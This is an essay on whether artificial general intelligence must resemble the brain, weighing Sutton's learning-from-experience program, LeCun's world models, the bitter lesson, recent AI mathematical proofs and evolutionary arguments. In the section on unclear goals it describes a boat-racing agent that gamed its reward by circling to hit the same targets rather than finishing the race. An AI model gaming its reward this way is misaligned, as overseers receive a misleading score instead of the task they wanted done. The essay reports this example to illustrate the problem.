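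Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, put the hypothesis into mathematical form. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, which therefore always has more capacity than the agent. They measure how much better the agent predicts if it keeps learning than if it stops. An agent that stops learning does worse on this measure whatever its size, though that is partly true by definition. Their experiments are more informative. Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler networks without the usual nonlinear functions adapted better as they grew. Continual learning may therefore be both necessary and something that standard tools do badly.

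Javed and Sutton also use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, the artificial examples that developers generate when human text runs short. Javed asked Sequoia's interviewers to imagine a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. He said somebody would have to understand the problem well enough to produce the right training examples, so human expertise would remain the bottleneck. One interviewer replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

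The hypothesis is plausible and counts heavily against a machine that learns nothing after its release. But it leaves open what form the later learning must take. An LLM can record a client's preferences in its notes. Javed accepts that such context is useful but insists that the model's weights must change too. He points to people who can no longer walk because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are. Some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, which takes much more than a note about the problem.

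### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Nichols also reports that the lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

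Javed concedes that just holding a trillion parameters in today's memory chips would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton replies that if computers double in performance every 18 months, they improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a 2,000-watt agent would be good enough now. But the energy efficiency of chips has doubled more slowly than that since about 2000, so most of the saving may have to come from better algorithms.

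Sutton seems to have become less confident in existing methods. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that current technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for the era of experience. When he launched Oak Lab, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The later statement makes the approach's feasibility harder to defend, because what had looked more like a change of emphasis now also depends on solving open research problems.

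Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed round. Silver told NVIDIA, which is helping to design the company's training systems, that researchers have largely solved the "easier problem" of building machines that know what people know. He wants a machine that discovers new knowledge. Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence* describes the goal as a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs without relying on human data. This goal is more extreme than the proposal in the 2025 essay, which gave human data a smaller role but still used it.

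### What learning from experience has achieved

The best-known success is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no records of human games. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

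Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by the temporal-difference method in the early 1990s. After about 1.5 million games against itself, it played nearly as well as the best human players. It is a better example than AlphaZero, which Sutton told Patel used the same method, because AlphaZero's published training procedure fits the value estimate to the final result of each game.

In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of a game's rules. Silver and Sutton recount that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated 100 million more by trial and error. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6%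 to 71.0%. The training program rewarded correct final answers and a required format, and used no human examples of how to reason. But the model had already learned from nearly 15 trillion tokens of text.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, describes Dreamer, a program that moves further from exact rules. Dreamer learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then practises in the situations it predicts. Using the same settings throughout, it learned more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations. Sutton told Sequoia's interviewers that AI had no examples of a system that learned a model and then planned with it, though he half expected someone to name one. Dreamer comes close, and DeepMind's earlier MuZero is clearly an example. Javed's narrower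 claim, that no system does this with abstractions it found for itself, is easier to defend.

In all these cases, a computer could score attempts quickly and with few resources. The results are strong evidence that a machine can surpass its teachers by learning from experience under those conditions. They are much weaker evidence that it could learn to govern a city, where people disagree about what counts as success.

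### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks that scaling up LLMs will not be enough, and according to The Tech he has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that pursues other methods. He set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, one network turns an observation, such as a video frame, into an abstract description. A second network predicts the description of what comes next, given an action. Because the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. To choose an action, it searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to its goals.

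LeCun's former group at Meta tested part of this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that the model could control robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place new objects. The small amount of robot data suggests that watching can replace a lot of trial and error, at least for simple movements.

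LeCun and Sutton agree that an intelligent machine must learn a world model and plan with it. They differ on the role of reward. In a 2016 lecture, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels or rewards was the cake and reinforcement learning only the cherry on top. Sutton holds that a system without a goal isn't intelligent, and that an agent should get its experience more from its own actions than from recorded video. He also wants the agent to keep learning throughout its life, whereas V-JEPA 2 learned in separate training phases.

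However, a world model may not require a special design. *General agents need world models* (Richens, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour. If an LLM became that capable, it would contain such a model even if nobody had designed one. The theorem supports Sutton and LeCun's view that world models are important, but not their view that getting one requires abandoning LLMs.

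### How much a reward can teach

LeCun's cake was partly a point about information. A result of pass or fail, with a probability p of passing, carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The result of an attempt that either succeeds or fails carries the most information, 1 bit on average, when the chance of success is one half. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each result carries only 0.08 bits on average. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly 1 bit per character, so a 500-word page of about 3,000 characters carries about 3,000 bits. The agent would need some 37,000 attempts to receive that much information, and each attempt might itself involve writing thousands of words.

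When a programming agent's code fails to compile, the agent may receive only a score of zero, with no indication of what went wrong. Shi, Chen and colleagues note in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* that it may then have to try thousands of times. In their method, the model writes a reflection on the failed attempt, uses it to try again, and then learns to produce the better attempt without it. They report gains of up to 81% on multi-step control tasks and up to 11% on reasoning tasks that involve tools. The reflections work because they use feedback that the score leaves out, such as error messages.

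Some bits are more useful than others. A reward bears directly on what the agent is trying to do, while much of the information on a page reflects the writer's choice of words. AlphaZero's 44 million chess results, with three possible outcomes each, came to less than 9 megabytes. That was enough because the program also examined hundreds of continuations before each move and trained its network to predict the moves this search ranked highest. By using the exact rules of chess, the search turned a small amount of reward into detailed training targets. An agent in the open world has no exact rules to search with, so it would need a very good world model to do the same.

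Sutton made a similar point when Patel asked whether reward could convey everything a new employee picks up. He said the agent learns from all its data, of which reward is a small but crucial part. Besides a policy for choosing actions and a value function for judging how things are going, the agent has a perception component and a world model, which learns from everything the agent senses. This answers the simplest form of the objection. It also brings Sutton closer to LeCun, since most of the agent's information comes from predicting observations. LLMs learn by prediction too, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether a machine should predict human text or the consequences of its own actions.

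### Unclear goals and costly mistakes

Many goals don't come with a score. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine measurements into a reward that suits each user. For someone who wants to get fit, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the network would adjust the formula when the user expressed dissatisfaction. The system could then learn mostly on its own, guided by a small amount of human feedback.

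This depends on people noticing when the measurements stop reflecting the goal. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. A spectator could see the problem at once, but it would be much harder to notice that a tutor had raised a student's exam results without teaching the student to speak Spanish. Silver and Sutton accept that their method cannot guarantee that an agent's goals will match people's.

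Trial and error can also be slow. A person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero practiced for about 240 such lifetimes. Software can play quickly, but a drug trial can't go faster than the human body responds, and a power company cannot allow thousands of blackouts while an agent learns. Silver and Sutton see some benefit in slow experiments, which might limit how fast AI could improve itself. They also admit that agents that act for long periods on their own give people fewer chances to intervene.

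Sutton's best answer to the problem of speed is that machines can share what they learn. Every child has to learn from scratch, but a digital agent could learn something once and copy it to other agents. Practice inside a world model would also reduce real mistakes, provided the model was accurate about dangerous situations, which are often the ones an agent has seen least.

### Whether imitation comes first

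Patel accepted much of Sutton's case, including the need for continual learning, but asked why that learning couldn't begin with an LLM. Imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. By the formula for information, a beginner who succeeds once in a million attempts gets an average of about 0.00002 bits from each attempt. If imitation raises the success rate to one in ten, the average rises to 0.47 bits, more than 20,000 times as much.

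Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something. He argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal that would make one answer right and another wrong. Patel pointed out that predicting the next token and adjusting to the error looks exactly like the learning from surprise that Sutton wants. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what it says. Patel's description fits the first phase of training, while Sutton's complaint applies best to a model whose weights no longer change. Sutton agreed that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, where it is trying to find a proof, but thought the physical world was different because a model has to learn how it works.

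Sutton also argued from history, as he had in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He said that starting from human knowledge need not do harm, but in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to those who rely on learning and computation. AlphaZero fits this pattern because it surpassed the versions of AlphaGo that had studied human games, but DeepSeek's model doesn't, because its reinforcement learning built on what it had already learned from human text. By 2026 Sutton was putting the point more mildly, telling Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed said that they didn't object to any amount of pre-training if the model could keep learning afterwards.

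Patel and Sutton disagreed most sharply about how children learn. Patel said that children begin by imitating the people around them, and Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use, and he denied that imitation is a basic process of animal learning. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called such learning a small addition to prediction and trial-and-error learning.

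The evidence from the first weeks of life favours Sutton. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly up to the age of nine weeks and reported in 2016 that the infants did not reliably imitate any of the gestures they saw. But in a 2005 study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children of three and four copied an adult's pointless actions in opening a transparent box, while chimpanzees skipped them and went straight for the reward. If copying helps explain why people accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees mostly don't, it is a large part of what an AGI would have to match.

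Some other animals imitate too. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song matches, and a finch that grows up without hearing one sings abnormally. Nobody shows the bird how to move its vocal muscles, so Sutton is right that it must find the movements by trial and error. But it judges each attempt against the song it memorised from another bird, much as a child learning to say "Paris" judges each attempt against the word as other people say it.

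## The case that AI does not need to resemble the brain

Many engineers accept that the brain proves human-level intelligence is possible but see no reason to copy its design. The artificial networks they use already have little in common with nerve tissue. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", and computational neuroscientists told the magazine that the difference was acceptable. People who reject the claim that general intelligence requires a brain-like design don't have to show that today's LLMs are AGI, only that nothing about the brain rules out other designs.

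### Birds and aeroplanes

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) compares the debate about AI to an imagined debate about flight in the late 1800s. A sceptic points out that birds flap, grow new feathers and soar for long distances by means nobody understands. An optimist answers that a flying machine will appear soon after engines deliver as much power for their weight as bird muscle does. Kokotajlo's assistant collected figures for historical engines, which reached that level at about the time of the first powered flight in 1903. The Wright brothers' engine produced roughly 110 watts per kilogram (about 12 horsepower from around 80 kilograms). Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, though insight and experiment determined who achieved it first.

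For AI, he takes the corresponding quantities to be network size and training length. He claims that more designs work when power is plentiful, so a workable one is easier to find. He doesn't claim that every design would work with enough power, since Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed with any engine.

Kokotajlo also explains why the brain would look intricate even if a simple design could match it. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances to kill the young. Natural selection therefore favoured instincts and tricks that saved resources. It was testing millions of individuals in every generation anyway, so elaborate improvements required little extra testing. Much of the brain's inborn structure may also exist to make animals want to survive and reproduce, without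 adding to their intelligence. If so, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build.

Anyone who thinks AI lacks some vital feature of the brain has to show that general intelligence requires the feature and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo considered data efficiency a good candidate, because nobody can practise running a company millions of times, but he remained unconvinced. A sceptic in 1895, he argued, could have claimed just as plausibly that aircraft would need a bird's energy efficiency.

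His milestone for AI was a network as large as the brain, trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime. Developers have trained networks with more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime, on Carlsmith's central estimate, but nobody has announced a network close to brain size, at about 10¹⁴ weights. It is too early to say whether AGI will follow the milestone as closely as aeroplanes followed the engine.

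The history of flight also offers some support to the other side. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and ended up with a machine that had wings. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards kept their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers' aircraft steered in a similar way. But Orville wrote in 1941 that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. Either way, an aeroplane shares a main principle with a bird, since both get lift by moving a wing through air. Brain-like AGI would similarly borrow main principles from the brain.

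But a hot-air balloon had already carried people in 1783 without using any principle of bird flight. Whether it refuted the idea that flying requires wings depends on whether drifting with the wind counts as flying, much as the claim that AGI must resemble the brain depends on what counts as AGI. Kokotajlo himself calls the comparison weak evidence and would like to see how often other inventions with a biological model followed the same course.

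### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson (Sutton, 2019)* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI. It argues that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, and research projects usually end before its limits show. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper and the general methods pull ahead.

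Chess programmers had tried to capture how masters think, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on a massive search through possible moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks later did better with far fewer assumptions. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

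Sutton's essay can be read as a warning against brain-like AI, but its argument may not apply to every brain-like design. A designer who adds a separate memory module because people have a hippocampus is building in a theory of how minds work, and Sutton thought such theories were too simple to capture what minds contain. He did not object to building in a method of learning. He ended by asking for agents that "can discover like we can", and if the cortex runs a compact, general learning algorithm, that algorithm might be what he wanted.

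Sutton's lesson would thus support borrowing a learning rule from the brain if it keeps improving with more computation, but not a trick that helps only because neurons are slow and the brain runs on 20 watts. Biology alone can't show which kind a given feature is, because no brain has ever had as much computing power as a data centre provides.

Researchers also dispute whether LLMs follow the lesson. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) that researchers at the leading labs treat the essay almost as scripture and assume that LLMs follow it because they improve predictably with more computation. Sutton disagrees because LLMs depend on human text. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy accepts part of this criticism because people choose the training data,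 the fine-tuning and the rewards, so an LLM is not the product of one clean algorithm. You On AI Field Guide's *The Bitter Lesson* reports a related objection from historians, that human knowledge became part of the systems that used computation more than it was displaced by them. This describes LLMs well, since they would have little to learn from without human knowledge, even though their developers didn't write it in by hand.

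### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy thinks Sutton's comparison with animals leaves out evolution. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi summarises Karpathy's view that an animal's own learning takes place within a much longer evolutionary process, which shaped its brain before birth. Karpathy also does not think AlphaZero shows that a machine can do without such a head start, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, so they start by imitating what people have posted online.

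Karpathy calls the results "ghosts". In interview remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he describes them as fully digital entities that mimic humans and start from a different point in the space of possible intelligences. He suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds, a line that also appears in Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*. He still thinks developers should make their ghosts more animal-like over time. One can therefore deny that AI must resemble the brain and still expect ideas from the brain to be useful.

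### If LLMs are not enough

The blogger Scott Alexander addresses people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he grants the first point for the sake of argument and asks how long the wait would be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. In a common version of the rule,

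chance of waiting more than s further years = t / (t + s)

The chance falls to one half when s equals t. Transformers date from 2017, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years, with a one-in-four chance that it takes no more than t/3, or three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a one-in-four chance that it takes no more than about five. He adds that the computers needed for a new advance would already exist, whereas much of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up.

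The estimate assumes that AGI needs only one such advance, and that the next big advance will be that one. Researchers might discover something as important as the transformer that doesn't help with continual learning, for example. But Alexander is right that "LLMs will fail" doesn't imply "AGI is distant", and Byrnes, who expects brain-like AGI to improve very fast once it works, would agree.

Alexander also expects AGI to be a neural network because the brain is one and already has general intelligence. The brain is good evidence that some kind of neural network can be enough for general intelligence, but it is little evidence that AGI will be one, just as no one could have concluded from birds that the first craft to carry people would have wings. The better reason to expect AGI to be a neural network is that neural networks have worked so well.

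### The Unique Games Conjecture

These arguments can show that the necessity claim lacks support, but only a working system can show that it is false. LLM-based systems have come closest to doing so in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used advanced number theory to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, wrote that a human would have needed to bet against Erdős, spend a long time on the problem and know a specialised branch of number theory. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the model combined existing ideas cleverly but did not pioneer any new technique.

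The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on October 6, is harder to describe that way. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which a solver gives each point in a network one of k colours. Each link between two points has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the solver can try each colour at one point and the rules determine the rest.

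Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few rules must be broken. For any small ε, and a large enough number of colours, it is NP-hard to tell these two cases apart:

- some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules
- no colouring obeys more than a fraction ε

If ε is 1%, the solver only has to distinguish a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is at most 1% solvable. NP-hard means that a fast method for doing this would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most experts think is impossible. The standard algorithm for splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

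Proofs in this area turn a known hard problem into a puzzle of this kind. They usually need an error-correcting code, which spreads each choice in the original problem over many points so that the rules can expose a false solution. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the long and short codes that researchers knew. She also called the paper horribly written and said nobody could read it without AI help. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published her messages the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. They gave her first impression, from that evening, and Aaronson thought hardly any human had yet understood any of the new proofs. But the proof has a Lean certificate, so its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

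Human experts were making progress on related problems at the same time. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that on September 11 Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof. Minzer and two students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had a related result but had not finished writing it up. They posted 95 pages three days later, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). They had proved the 4-to-1 version, in which up to four colours at one end may match the same colour at the other, a weaker result than OpenAI's. Their proof also used a new code and followed seven years of work by Minzer on such questions.

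The conjecture was one of 372 problems that OpenAI's system solved, out of about 4,000 that the company gave it. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that a single model solved them, mostly from one prompt and with an average of three hours of computation per solution. The system also made mistakes. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day and patched 14 others because of a sign error.

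### The invariant subspace problem

On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to a problem about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The problem is whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, such as ℓ², the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The operator must be bounded, so it can stretch points by at most a fixed factor, and the subspace must be closed, so it contains the limits of its sequences.

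Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how hard the invariant subspace problem had been for people. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that every compact operator, a type that behaves somewhat like a finite-dimensional one, has a nontrivial invariant subspace. Per Enflo and Charles Read later found operators without one in the broader class of Banach spaces. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has one, then withdrew it after a gap was found. Enflo published his own argument for the same claim in 2023.

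The answer is no. In a five-page paper, an internal version of Claude constructed an operator on ℓ² with no invariant subspace of the required kind. The construction starts with operators on small finite-dimensional spaces and extends them to larger and larger ones. Each of these operators has invariant subspaces, as it must, but their limit has none of the required kind.

Claude started from an OpenAI construction, which it read on November 5. That construction settled a weaker question, about subspaces that stay invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) OpenAI's version separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator. Such a projection always maps the space onto an invariant subspace, so the method could not settle the harder question as it stood. Claude instead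 joined copies of the same block with tiny disturbances, and it had the proof by November 14.

CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proof is 3,640 lines long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof, ran it through three proof checkers and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step explanation for human readers. The proof is therefore a different kind of achievement from the Unique Games proof, because it makes a short, intelligible change to an earlier idea that came from another AI.

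### Predictions after the proofs

In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries. The Indian Express reported a broad version of his claim, that such models are good only at imitating their training data and cannot evaluate their own output. If "generative AI" includes the LLM-based systems people use, the claim was already wrong in June, because the unit-distance result had appeared in May. The proofs that followed in the autumn make the claim untenable.

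The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* gives a narrower version. Sutton describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He says ordinary generative models produce variations but don't evaluate them, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". He exempts systems that add search, proof checkers or a clear goal, and credits AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with true discovery. The mathematical results don't contradict this version, because the systems behind them could evaluate their work. But it applies only to models without evaluation, which the leading labs no longer rely on for research, so it gives no reason to think that LLMs are a dead end.

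Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, saw no leap in creativity, according to El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026). The article appeared five days before the Unique Games proof. If other experts come to share Moshkovitz's view of the new code, the proof made Abouzaid's judgement out of date.

Byrnes's prediction that LLMs will never reach superintelligence has not failed, since superintelligence would have to surpass people in essentially every field. But it has lost some support. Byrnes believes that LLMs lack the core ability to work things out, and mathematics is where one would most expect that lack to show. He can still point to the projects in his own definition of AGI, such as founding a company and managing it for years without human help, which nobody has shown an LLM doing.

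### What the proofs leave open

It isn't clear which part of the training is responsible. Developers train these systems by reinforcement learning as well as on text, and only a comparison with a model trained only on text, using the same problems, would show how much each contributes. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals learn, so a defender of the necessity claim could count it among the brain's main principles. That would preserve the claim, but LLMs would then meet its requirement too, and it would no longer favour machines with a cortex-like learning algorithm.

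Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, since the relevant knowledge exists as text and a computer can check the proofs. People chose the 4,000 problems, and the system failed to solve about nine in ten of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the system failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kinds it can't solve. The article also describes an open letter from 28 Fields Medal winners, who warned that using open problems as a benchmark could close off lines of inquiry without producing new questions or understanding. Choosing fruitful questions is part of a mathematician's work, and the October release hardly tested it. Tests of continual learning and of unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, measure other abilities that theorem-proving doesn't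 test.

If LLMs reached general intelligence, that would show that AI doesn't need to resemble the brain, but not that brain-like AI would fail. Similarly, the success of aeroplanes didn't rule out flapping flight. In 2011, almost a century after airlines began carrying passengers, the American company AeroVironment demonstrated a 19-gram robotic hummingbird that hovered and steered using only its wings.

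## The case that resemblance does not carry the brain's success over

The robotic hummingbird flew because its designers understood how flapping wings produce lift. People who copied birds without that understanding did worse. In 1507 John Damian, an alchemist at the Scottish court, put on feather wings, jumped from the walls of Stirling Castle to fly to France, and broke his thigh. According to a bishop writing decades later, Damian blamed the hen feathers in the wings, because hens prefer dunghills to the sky.

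Critics suspect that the builders of brain-like AGI are in a similar position to Damian. A machine's resemblance to the brain is evidence of future intelligence only if the two share the features that make the brain intelligent. Damian copied what he could see, and when that failed, he had no theory of flight to help him work out what was missing. The sufficiency claim fails in the same way if a proposed list of the brain's main principles omits something essential, and the feasibility claim becomes doubtful if nobody can work out what was omitted.

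### When every feature has to be right

Small risks of missing a necessary feature add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence needs ten features of the brain, and that a design has a 90% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it captures all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of success would be much higher if engineers could replace some of these features with others.

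| Illustrative assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten features, all needed | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% |
| Twenty features, all needed | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% |
| Ten features, and engineers find a substitute for half of those they miss | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| Ten features, any nine of which are enough | 74% |

The ten features are unlikely to be independent. One correct theory of the cortex might supply all of them, and one mistaken theory might get most of them wrong. Builders can also try more than once. If each missing feature visibly weakens the system, they can fix the design one feature at a time, and poor odds on the first attempt hardly matter. But if a system with nine of the features performs no better than one with five, builders can't tell from its failure how close the design was.

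There are plausible candidates for features that brain-like AI might be missing. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, from the software research company Galois, lists several that ordinary neural networks lack. The brain has many types of neuron and synapse. It grows new connections and loses old ones, and its glia, cells long thought only to support neurons, seem to take part in learning. Single neurons may also do more than artificial units. Some human cortical neurons appear able to compute "exclusive or", responding when exactly one of two inputs is active.

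A standard artificial unit can't do this because it adds up its inputs, so if either input alone activates it, both together will too. But three units can do it together. One detects that at least one input is active, another detects that both are, and the third subtracts the second result from the first. Engineers can replace this feature of neurons with a few extra units. A long list of differences between brains and networks is weak evidence against AI until somebody shows which differences have no such substitute.

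Galois concedes that AGI may need none of these features. If it does need them, the company thinks the main obstacle is the lack of theories that connect single neurons to abilities such as language. This objection is about whether people can build such a machine, and it leaves open whether a machine with the right principles would succeed.

### A success that every observer would see

The brain's origin seems to offer some reassurance. If blind evolution could produce human intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers who plan ahead should manage it too. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued along these lines. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw. They compare two possibilities:

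- *Non-hard Intelligence*: simple algorithms for intelligence are common, small improvements lead smoothly towards them, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level minds.
- *Hard Intelligence*: workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such minds.

Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, every civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because nobody is there to ask on planets where intelligence didn't evolve. The mere fact that people evolved may therefore be no evidence about how hard it was.

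Whether it is evidence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this wakes up and finds that their room is among the first ten.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so a person in one of those rooms should put the probability of heads at 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before seeing the room number, the person should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that the room is one of the first ten cancels this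 advantage and leaves the odds even.

The Self-Indication Assumption favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because Non-hard Intelligence predicts that many times more observers. A factor that large would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption here. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with intelligent beings as the group to sample from, both possibilities predict equally well that people will find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the choice between them has to rest on other facts about evolution.

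### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

One such fact is that clever animals evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, and one named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from the human line about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

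Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but nothing guarantees that they will find clever animals on other branches. These cases are therefore good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to an animal as clever as a crow is not extraordinarily hard. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to evolve a simple nervous system in the first place, or to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, which may have had some lucky feature that made later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

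Human-level intelligence appeared only once. That isn't strong evidence that it's hard to evolve, since the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. But a crow's brain may work in a way that can't scale up to human thought. In slides published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Shulman leaves open three possibilities: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step from animals such as chimpanzees and crows is hard, or the shared ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

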